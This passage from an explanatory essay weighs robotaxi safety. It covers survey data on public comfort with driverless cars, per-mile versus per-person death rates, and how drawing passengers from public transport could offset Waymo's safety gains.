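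These surveys measured comfort or trust, so they don't show what level of safety would satisfy people. Someone may feel uncomfortable because they don't know Waymo's record, don't believe it, or dislike giving up control. In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 25% would be comfortable riding alone in a driverless car and 22% would be comfortable walking or cycling near one. Pedestrians' discomfort matters more for regulation than passengers' does, because pedestrians can't avoid driverless cars by choosing a different taxi.

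Among people who had ridden in a driverless car, 72% would be comfortable riding in one alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. Part of this gap must exist because people who were already comfortable with the idea were more likely to try it. But about three-quarters of each group wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport.

Familiarity with automation in general hasn't made people more comfortable with robotaxis. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that comfort with fully automated trains rose while comfort with robotaxis fell. Worry about bad human drivers hardly increases support for AI drivers either. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, analysed a 2024 Pew survey and found that people who worried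 more about local driving were slightly more favourable to AI drivers. But they were also warier of AI in general, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

### Deaths per mile or deaths per person

Road deaths can rise even if every robotaxi mile is safer than a human-driven one, if people travel much more by car. Koopman therefore prefers to judge the transport system by deaths per person. The US had about 11 road deaths per 100,000 people in 2025. An 11% increase in driving would cancel the benefit of a 10% fall in the death rate per mile, while it would take five times as much driving to cancel an 80% fall.

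Passengers who switch from trains or buses are a bigger problem, because public transport is already so safe. According to Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox*, it is 95% safer than cars. If that applies per passenger-mile, the table shows how many robotaxi passengers would have to come from human-driven cars for total harm to fall. It assumes that everyone else comes from public transport and that each car carries one passenger. The last column adds the estimated 0.71 empty miles that Waymo's cars in California drive for each passenger mile.

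| Robotaxi's risk per mile, compared with human drivers | Share needed from human-driven cars, without empty miles | Share needed with empty miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | 89% | Impossible |
| 50% lower | 47% | 85% |
| 82% lower | 14% | 27% |

A robotaxi barely safer than a human driver could easily increase total harm. One as safe as Waymo's injury record suggests its cars are would reduce total harm unless nearly three-quarters of its passengers came from trains and buses. Koopman and Widen warn that, in the longer term, if public transport loses passengers and money, services may be cut and the remaining passengers may also have to travel by car.

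Streetsblog looked for a benefit in city totals and didn't find one. In San Francisco, traffic injuries went from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths from 26 to 27. Streetsblog calls the change in injuries a 2.6% rise, but its own figures give 0.4%. Two such years could easily differ by 150 injuries by chance. At Waymo's reported Bay Area rates, replacing 10 million miles of human driving in a year would mean only about 40 fewer police-recorded injury crashes, so a benefit of that size might not show up in the city's total. Streetsblog also reports that pedestrian deaths in Phoenix rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023, but Waymo drove most of its Phoenix miles after 2023.

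Piper accepts that robotaxis could draw people away from safer trains, but treats this as a separate question from whether Waymo's cars are safe. One of her readers objected that Waymo sells rides, not cars, so it matters whether its passengers would otherwise have driven, called an Uber or caught a bus. The reader is right when a city is deciding whether to license the service. But Waymo has limited control over how many people switch, and the city has other options besides licensing, such as charging for miles driven without passengers or improving its buses.

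Deaths per person also leaves out the benefits of travelling more. A reader of Koopman's essay pointed out that a strictly enforced 40 mph limit on interstate highways would reduce crashes, but that society wouldn't and shouldn't accept the trade-off. If a robotaxi lets someone who can't drive visit friends she otherwise wouldn't have seen, the trip slightly raises expected road deaths per person, but that isn't a good reason to refuse her the ride.
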